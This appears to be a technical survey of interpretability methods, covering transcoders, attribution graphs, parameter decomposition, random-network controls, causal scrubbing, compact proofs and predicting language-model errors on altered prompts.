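Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers in a row. With a separate transcoder for every layer, the explanation becomes a long chain of near-duplicate features. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later layers. In an example about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders to 2.3.

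But the shorter path can leave out something the model does. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The per-layer Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction and is unfaithful to the extent that the interaction happens in the model.

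A network with a known mechanism gives a clearer case. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

When a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and when c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, four first-layer features each activated on one of the four inputs for which i is 1, and wrote that value directly into the second layer's output. A per-layer transcoder can't skip the second layer in this way, and it kept both steps.

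An intervention can separate the two accounts, even though they agree on all 16 inputs. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If we set e to 0 before the second layer, the network gives i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. According to the cross-layer transcoder, i should stay at 1, because its route to i doesn't pass through e.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. In the version used by Ameisen and colleagues, the penalty for an active feature depends on the length of all its output vectors concatenated into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have a total length of 4. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers therefore adds little to the penalty. One proposed fix is to penalise each layer separately, but a researcher who tried this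 on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how the active features were distributed across layers.

A lookup table shortcut needs far more features when there are more inputs. With ten pairs of inputs instead of two, it would need 1,024 features just for the inputs that give 1, so a transcoder might have to learn the intermediate steps.

The evidence from real language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, almost all of the traced contribution to the answer came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, but built up steadily across layers with per-layer transcoders.

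The two kinds of transcoder can also support different conclusions about memorisation. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders had a feature for lists of present-tense verbs that contributes to this prediction. Such features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching feature, and its graph suggested that the model simply looks up a memorised text.

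Nobody knows the true circuit here, so the per-layer account could be the wrong one. But the interventions show that the direction for present-tense verbs affects the output, so an explanation that leaves it out is hard to accept.

### Checking a graph against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested a cross-layer transcoder's explanations on the model itself, because the transcoder might use different mechanisms from the model. They replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The test prompts were all ones that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, and the modified model chose the same next token on only 50% of them.

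For each prompt they study, they therefore add the transcoder's error back as a fixed correction and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run. The adjusted replacement matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but only because these adjustments force it to. They use it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

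To check a graph, researchers change some features in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly, and its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the sum's approximate size. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path, left the others mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts a last digit of 2, from 6 plus 6.

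For 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. This is good evidence that the graphs identify the connections that matter, but the comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether a feature excites or inhibits another.

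The other measurement compared how the same change affected activations in the adjusted replacement and the original. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones, although they reconstruct activations more accurately. Per-layer transcoders had similar directional agreement, so neither kind had a clear advantage on this test.

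Experiments will almost certainly confirm some parts of a graph, because with attention held fixed, a direct connection between two features depends only on fixed weights that the graph and the experiment share. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will nearly always lower B, so the informative result is whether C also falls. Ameisen and colleagues also call their validation coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the answer changed.

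Graphs can also omit the part of the computation that a reader most wants to see. Because attention is held fixed, they don't show why a head attends where it does. When Haiku chose "1945" from a list of dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer to a feature marking the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct.

Unusual inputs cause a different gap in the explanation. In one prompt, the user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. For the scrambled words, the graph showed almost nothing but corrections for the transcoder's errors, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text, and people would especially want a reliable explanation for inputs like this.

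### Splitting the weights

The false feature for p came from the data and the sparsity penalty, and nothing in the layer corresponds to it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general weakness of transcoders. A transcoder has a different structure from the layer it replaces and is usually much wider, so it can learn computations that the layer couldn't perform. In the extreme case, it could memorise the dataset by giving every training text its own feature.

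A milder form of this is feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Researchers have also obtained readable features from sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, so a readable feature may reflect the structure of the text more than anything the model has learned to do.

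Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights instead. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to search because training stores a network's mechanisms there. The method splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few pieces as possible needed for any one input. Any combination of pieces is a possible set of weights for the same network, so it can't perform a computation that the network's architecture couldn't.

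*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so the method used a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses much smaller pieces, each of which belongs to a single weight matrix, reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network learns to predict which pieces are needed for each input, and training tests its predictions by removing random amounts of the others.

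Bushnaq and colleagues replaced part of this random testing with an adversary that searches, on each input, for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose full or partial removal most damages the output. Training then reduces that damage. To see why combinations matter, suppose a weight matrix copies two numbers unchanged. A faithful split has piece A, which copies the first number, and piece C, which copies the second, and the input (1, 1) needs both. An unfaithful split adds piece B, which writes the average of the two numbers in both places, and a fourth piece that cancels B, so the total is still correct.

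| Pieces left on | Output for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| B | (1, 1) |
| All four | (1, 1) |
| A and B | (2, 1) |

B alone gives the right output, so only one piece seems necessary, and a penalty on the number of pieces favours the unfaithful split. Removing all the other pieces together doesn't reveal the problem, but removing only some of them does. The faithful split passes this second test because, on the input (1, 0), piece C contributes nothing whether it is on or off.

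### What the adversary still finds

Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into pieces, covering all the model's matrices except those that convert between tokens and activations. The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and needed 205 of them for a typical token. Many pieces were readable, and some spanned multiple attention heads, such as a pair that made several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens.

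The pieces also affect the model's output. When the researchers removed two pieces that help the model close an angle bracket, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.046. Feature splitting did not appear either. When the researchers made between half and four times as many pieces available as in the main experiment, the method still used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders used more features almost in proportion to the number available.

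But with just the needed pieces switched on, the model predicted text only about as well as the original had 8% to 12% of the way through training. An adversary can also still change the output by choosing which unneeded pieces to remove. The table shows how far the output moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, as the adversary took more steps to choose them.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL divergence from the original |
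|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 320 steps the output barely resembles the original's, although every removed piece was supposed to be irrelevant. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal. In a network with superposition, an adversary can combine many tiny side effects from unused parts until they change the answer, even if people would accept how the network was split into parts. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals a researcher would realistically make. They want robustness so that explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole model. Their rule is sensible, but it doesn't establish how much robustness that requires.

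VPD reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders with the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. That clear lead disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on matching objectives, although VPD did better than transcoders on objectives it had not been trained for.

In a test of practical use, they edited one piece by hand so that the model would finish every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had the same effect with fewer side effects. They had also chosen the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it.

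### Larger models

Transcoders have also been trained on much larger models. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The interventions on Haiku support explanations of how the model handles particular prompts, but they don't show that the transcoder works as the model does in general.

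Researchers have only begun to apply parameter decomposition to models of that kind. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split one weight matrix in each of three pretrained models, the largest with eight billion parameters. Their method, ASPD, learns features of the activations and pieces of the weights together, and each feature switches one piece on or off. ASPD learns from the output of the matrix, whereas VPD learns from the output of the whole model, which may be many layers away.

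An intruder test measured readability. A language model is given four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models, although Bushnaq and colleagues had found its pieces about as readable as transcoder features in the model they studied, once they ignored the weakest activations. On Qwen-3-8B, removing ASPD's pieces was also 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, meaning that it changed the intended feature more than others. Removing VPD's pieces was no more selective than removing random ones.

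Cao and colleagues treat the transcoder in the table as a special case of parameter decomposition, in which a piece reads the same direction that determines whether it is active. If they are right, the two approaches differ more in what they require of the pieces than in what they split. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, but left it out because its effects on their measures were mixed or negative.

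Those measures don't test for the error the requirement is meant to prevent. Olah's false feature for p would do extremely well in an intruder test, since everything that activates it is alike. The selectivity result is better evidence because it comes from changing the weights, but it only covers removing chosen pieces, not the combinations an adversary would pick.

Cao and colleagues also split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looked for the IOI circuit among them. They found pieces matching several of the roles that Wang and colleagues had given to attention heads. Removing one pair of pieces from a head in layer 8 greatly weakened the head's attention to the repeated name, as expected from the pair's role in the circuit. Some pieces responded more broadly than the mechanism required. For example, one responded to any token that follows a name, rather than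 specifically to the token that followed "John".

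## Control tests and proofs: how an explanation can be shown wrong

An explanation's high score means little unless we know what a wrong explanation would have scored. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could in principle prove them wrong. They think many current claims fall short of this, partly because the evidence often doesn't single out one cause.

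### Networks with nothing to explain

The simplest control is to run an explanation method on a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. When they replaced the trained weights with random ones, the maps could still look plausible, so a plausible map is not evidence that it reflects anything the network has learned.

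In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on five versions of each.

- The ordinary trained model.
- A model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained ones.
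- A model that kept the trained weights for converting between tokens and activations, but had random weights everywhere else.
- The model as it was before training began.
- A control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of every token, so that no word ever looked the same twice.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model labelled each feature, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had really activated that feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations about as accurately in the randomised models as in the trained one. The scores differed more in small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in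 one-layer models in 2023.

These features may still describe the random networks correctly. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a feature can respond only to the word "Thursday", which makes it easy to label. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy, which is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the randomised models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. Training had evidently produced something that the label scores did not reflect. High entropy doesn't prove learning either, because it was high throughout the control.

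### A null hypothesis for explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this kind of control into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found "active" regions in the salmon's brain.

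The paper proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data. They should then test it against a null hypothesis, which here is that a network without the supposed mechanism would have given an equally good result. To do so, they apply the whole method to B randomised networks and count how many, k, score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (1 + B)

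If 3 of 100 random networks match the real score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them match the real score, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The paper applied the test to probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was favourable did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomised versions of the model. Words such as "awful" presumably remain detectable after passing through random layers. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random models only in the middle layers. The test measures what training has added, and the paper points out that the other layers can still contain part-of-speech information, because much of it is already present in the tokens.

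A third experiment found a real effect, but a smaller one than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia's activations. Before the first layer, the probes already explained about 45% of the variance. This fell to about 38% after the activations had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so the model had learned some geography beyond what its word representations contained.

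Researchers can also randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, and each choice tests a different null hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues applied formal tests to six published circuits. They checked how well each circuit preserved the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour was confined to the circuit and whether the circuit contained unnecessary parts.

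*The Dead Salmons* itself calls passing a comparison with random networks a low bar. The comparison would expose the flexible alignment maps that scored perfectly on untrained models. But it could easily miss a parasite feature, because the two directions that such a feature joins were both created by training.

### Stating the questions in advance

To deal with explanations that perform equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state which causal questions an explanation must answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure the error in its answers. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error over those questions.

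Its smallest example is a network that copies an input bit X into two cells, A and B, and outputs 1 if either cell contains 1. A circuit that leaves out a cell treats it as always 0, so it predicts that changing that cell by hand will have no effect. The table shows how often each circuit's output is wrong if X is 1 half the time. The last column averages over setting A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 and B to 1.

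| Circuit | Errors on ordinary runs | Errors when someone sets A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cell | 50% | 75% |
| A only | 0% | 25% |
| B only | 0% | 25% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits score equally well on ordinary runs. Choosing the smallest doesn't break the tie, because A and B play identical roles. Adding the interventions leaves one best circuit. If researchers had asked only about ordinary runs, they should have reported all three circuits.

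Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer them all correctly. The questions to add are obvious in this network, but in a large network different backup routes may operate on different inputs. The paper describes finding interventions that separate these routes as an open problem.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, offers a systematic way to derive interventions from the explanation itself. If a component records only whether a number is above 3, then swapping its activations for 5 and 8 shouldn't affect the network's performance.

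A researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. A program then repeats the following procedure many times.

1. Pick a random reference input from the dataset and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. For each part that the explanation treats as important, pick a random input that gives the same value at that step, and use that input when choosing swaps for the parts before it.
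3. For parts that the explanation treats as unimportant, take the activations from any random input.
4. Run the network with this mixture of activations and compare its output with the correct answer.

If the average performance stays close to that of the intact network, the explanation passes.

Suppose a network takes two numbers. Component A outputs 1 if the first is above 3, component B outputs 1 if the second is above 3, and the network answers "yes" if either outputs 1. If an explanation describes exactly these steps, no swap it permits will change the network's answer. For the reference input (5, 1), the right answer is "yes", so at the final step the program may pick any other input with that answer, such as (1, 7). To match (1, 7), it then gives A a first number no higher than 3, perhaps from (2, 9), and B a second number above 3, perhaps from (8, 6). A outputs 0 and B outputs 1,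 so the network still answers "yes", although neither component received the reference input.

To test the false explanation that only A matters, the program feeds B random inputs. When A outputs 1, the answer stays right, but when A outputs 0, the answer depends on B's random input. The table assumes that the first number is above 3 half the time, whatever the second number is.

| Inputs whose second number is above 3 | Accuracy after the swaps |
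|---|---|
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 0% | 100% |

The network and the explanation are the same in every row, so the verdict depends only on the dataset. In the last row B never varies, so no swap can reveal its effect. A researcher who gets 99% might reasonably call the explanation nearly complete, although it fails on half of the inputs with a large second number.

### When errors cancel

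Comparing averages can hide errors in an explanation, even on a good dataset. Suppose a network should copy a bit, but a faulty component reverses its answer on a particular 10% of inputs, so its accuracy is 90%. If an explanation leaves out the faulty component, the program is allowed to swap that component's activations between inputs at random. The reversals then fall on a random 10% of inputs, and accuracy is still 90%, because the swaps correct 9% of the answers and spoil another 9%.

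Comparing the altered network with the original input by input would reveal the problem, because they agree on only 82% of inputs. Redwood Research lets researchers choose what to measure, so they could measure this agreement instead of accuracy. The choice would matter for GPT-2 small, which fails on most sentences about keys. Swapping objects could move the failures to other sentences without changing their number, so a test of average accuracy might pass an explanation that treats the object as irrelevant.

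Causal scrubbing also favours explanations that claim little. One that permits no swaps gets a perfect score, so researchers have to consider how specific an explanation is as well as its score. The procedure tests only which inputs are interchangeable at each step, so it can't distinguish "A records whether the number is above 3" from "A records whether it is 3 or below", although these give opposite readings of the activation. Redwood Research accepts that the method can't eliminate every wrong explanation, and treats a pass as an argument that later evidence might overturn.

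### From an explanation to a guarantee

A proof can cover every input and every combination of errors. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block, and its task was to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 such models from different random starts, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

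In their explanation, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so most of its attention goes to the largest. The head then copies whatever it attends to, and the model's other routes from input to output contribute very little.

Running a model with 64^4 possible inputs (about 16.8 million) on every one of them proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. An explanation is useful if it makes the proof shorter. The shorter proof uses the explained part of the model and assumes the worst case for the rest. If the explained part puts the right answer 5 points ahead on some input, and the rest can change that gap by at most 2, the model must be right. If the rest could change the gap by 6, the proof fails for that input, even if the model in fact gets it right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds.

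The proof can check fewer cases partly because an attention head averages information from the numbers in the input. For example, if the model answers 40 for every sequence that ends in 9, has 40 as its largest number and contains at most one of 3 and 17, it must also answer 40 when both are present, as in 3, 40, 17, 9. The proof therefore needs to check only combinations of three numbers. Shorter proofs avoid even that by using more of the explanation.

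| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2^47 |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Check combinations of two | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts hardly vary | 34.9% | 2^21 |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same number of operations and differ only in whether they use a piece of understanding, so comparing them shows how much that understanding helps.

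Gross and colleagues also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee. Some of their short proofs assume that the head compares numbers along a single direction, which encodes size. Across the 151 models, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher where this assumption was closer to the truth, even among proofs of the same length. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy. This supports using the guarantee as a rough measure of faithfulness.

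### Rival explanations of the same network

Networks that combine permutations are a harder test, because researchers have published conflicting explanations of them. Five items can be rearranged in 120 ways. Each network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. This gives 14,400 possible inputs, and networks with one hidden layer learn to answer almost all of them correctly.

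Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Each rearrangement can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. According to this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the numbers on the diagonal. For the matrices that their main network used most, this score is the number of items left in their original places, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, because undoing it puts all five items back, and no other candidate scores more than 2.

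The evidence for the explanation looked strong. Two patterns it predicted accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the main network's outputs, and removing the remaining variation did not make the network's answers worse. Removing the part of the hidden layer that represented the matrix product raised the network's loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. They argued that each neuron tests where particular items end up. Suppose a neuron tests whether item 1 finishes in position 5. The first rearrangement moves item 1 to some position, and the second moves whatever is in some position to position 5. The neuron receives a number for each of these two positions, with opposite signs. If the positions are the same,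 the numbers cancel, which means that item 1 finishes in position 5. If they differ, the total isn't zero, but the neuron responds only to positive totals, so another neuron has to cover the negative ones. Tests for all 25 combinations of item and position are enough to identify the answer.

Their evidence looked just as strong. When they removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern from the 128 networks they had trained, 126 of the networks lost no accuracy. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected from the cancelling numbers. When they made each neuron respond to negative totals as well as positive ones, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They say the matrix explanation doesn't predict this improvement.

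Output scores could hardly settle the dispute. In this example, both explanations rank each candidate answer by how many items it sends to the same place as the right answer does. Stander and colleagues also prove that the two explanations' scores are correlated more widely, so their explanation is also consistent with the match between the network's outputs and the matrix patterns.

### Checking the rivals by proof

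In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In many of the networks, the matrices rearrange a set of five evenly spaced vectors, just as the inputs rearrange five items. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors, and a complete group of neurons covers all 25 pairs. Together, the neurons in a complete group give each candidate answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

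This explains why networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another with the same dimensions, which the matrix account did not explain. The smallest suitable set for the common type has five vectors, so a complete group needs 25 neurons. For the rare type, the smallest set has ten vectors, so a complete group needs 100.

The explanation also makes a short proof possible. If a network followed it perfectly, a single run would show how the network performed on all 14,400 inputs. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds this idealised network from the explanation, calculates how much higher it scores the right answer than any other, and works out how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. They tried this on 100 networks and wrote a similar program for the position tests that Stander and colleagues proposed.

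| Basis of the proof | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% |
| Position tests | 0% |

The proof from sets of vectors took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The difference is modest, but it would grow with the number of possible rearrangements. The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half.

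When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that many of these networks did not follow the explanation. In some, certain pairs of vectors had no neuron. In others, the neurons didn't all measure the vectors along the same direction, so the argument that one run covers every input did not hold. Among the 55% of networks without either problem, the mean guarantee was 91.7%. Yet all the networks fitted both earlier papers' descriptions of individual neurons, so those descriptions could not have revealed that the networks worked differently.

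The interventions had not revealed it either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the position-test explanation can't be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. An intervention can refute an explanation decisively. For example, if reversing one input's sign had left accuracy at 100%, the idea of cancelling numbers would have been wrong. But passing the test is weaker evidence, because other mechanisms may pass it too.

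Proofs have the opposite weakness. A high guarantee from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but Wu and colleagues stress that a guarantee of 0% is not strong evidence against one. The position tests, for example, are a real property of the neurons, but they score 0% because they leave many weights unspecified and the proof has to allow for the worst possible values of all of them. Someone might also find a way to turn the same explanation into a proof with a higher guarantee.

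These guarantees concern correct answers, not agreement with the network, so they give no information about the inputs a network gets wrong. This hardly matters for networks that are almost never wrong. If a model fails systematically, researchers would need to prove something about its actual outputs, which the method of Gross and colleagues allows in principle.

### Why proofs are hard to extend

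*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation, whatever method produced it. But the networks in both case studies have one layer and few enough inputs to check them all. Such proofs are much harder for deeper networks, because worst-case errors multiply. Suppose each step of a calculation could increase an error by up to 10%. After three steps the worst case is 1.33 times the original error, and after thirty it is more than 17 times. In practice many errors cancel, but any cancellation used in a proof needs a justification.

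Gross and colleagues found this problem even in a single attention head. When they simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out in full avoided this but lost the saving from simplifying them. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why small errors don't build up.

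They suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead of the worst one. That could make larger networks manageable, but the estimate would no longer rule out a rare input on which the explanation fails. A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do on every possible input, which is easy to write for a task like naming the largest number but hard for one like refusing harmful requests.

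## Using an explanation to predict behaviour on new inputs

Researchers can test whether an explanation of a large language model helps them predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, though nobody can yet prove that an explanation holds on every input. If explanations that track the causes of behaviour generalise better, they should predict it more accurately than methods that ignore those causes. The results so far are mixed, and Lee and colleagues describe detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for current interpretability.

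### Predicting a model's mistakes

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for causal explanations. The researchers gave five tasks to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

- Names: the IOI task, with an instruction to give the name that isn't repeated.
- Prices: say whether an item costs between two given amounts.
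- Cities: name the country that a city is in.
- Exam questions: answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects.
- Harry Potter: obey an instruction to pretend not to know the books when a user asks which book a passage comes from.

They then changed details that should not affect the answer. They replaced common American names with the names of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese, changed the currency symbol, added typos, or reworded the question. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. On the names task, for example, accuracy fell from 98% to 83% with Chinese names and to 71% with reworded prompts.

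For each prompt, a prediction method scores how likely the model's answer is to be right. The researchers measured each method by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In a task like IOI, predicting whether the model's answer is right is the same as predicting whether the explanation matches the model on that input. The proposed algorithm always gives the right name, so the model makes a mistake exactly when it departs from the algorithm.

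### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues took algorithms that earlier researchers had proposed and used distributed alignment search to locate each algorithm's key variable in the activations. In the names task, the variable records whether the correct name came first or second. They found it in 256 dimensions of the residual stream around layers 9 to 12, where a name appears for the second time.

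Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model has computed this variable properly on a new prompt.

1. Run the new prompt, in which Mary and John are at work and John gives something away, and record the activations that stand for "first".
2. Take a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly. Here Anna and Tom are at work and Anna gives something away, so the right answer is "Tom", the second name.
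3. Run the familiar prompt again with the recorded activations in place of its own. If they really carry "first", the model should now answer "Anna".
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the expected name.

If the expected name appears in nine runs out of ten, the score is 0.9, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. If the Chinese names have stopped the model from working out the position, the copied activations should produce the expected name less often, and the score should fall. Using many familiar prompts averages out the influence of their other content.

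The test for the cities task checks whether the copied activations reproduce the model's own answer in other prompts. A model that has learned the wrong country for a city could pass, because the wrong country would carry over just as reliably. The method can detect when the model departs from its usual mechanism, but not when that mechanism retrieves a false fact.

Value probing takes less computation because it needs no extra runs with copied activations. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to distinguish the variable's values, such as "first" and "second". The score for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value. A probability of 0.98 suggests that the activations clearly encode one position, while 0.55 suggests that they lie between the two groups. The score doesn't measure whether the position is correct.

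Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which are scarce when a model does well. The researchers compared them with two established approaches. One measures confidence by the probability the model assigns to its own output. The other trains a probe to tell right answers from wrong ones, usually using the activations at the last token of the prompt.

### Results on altered prompts

Before the prompts were changed, a probe on the last token, which ignores causes, scored slightly higher than counterfactual simulation, with 0.955 against 0.907 on the prices task and 0.940 against 0.919 on Harry Potter. The table shows one of the two altered versions of each task, with the best of several confidence measures.

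| Change to the prompt | Counterfactual simulation | Probe on the last token | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| Different currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Example cities all from Suriname | 0.931 | 0.858 | 0.739 |
| Extra option claiming that A is correct | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.772 | 0.648 | 0.739 |

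Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 altered versions, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

A further experiment varied the size of the change. Each prompt about a city began with two examples, both from one country. With Vietnamese examples, the model got 89% of answers right, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its mistakes almost equally well (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. The best confidence score fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

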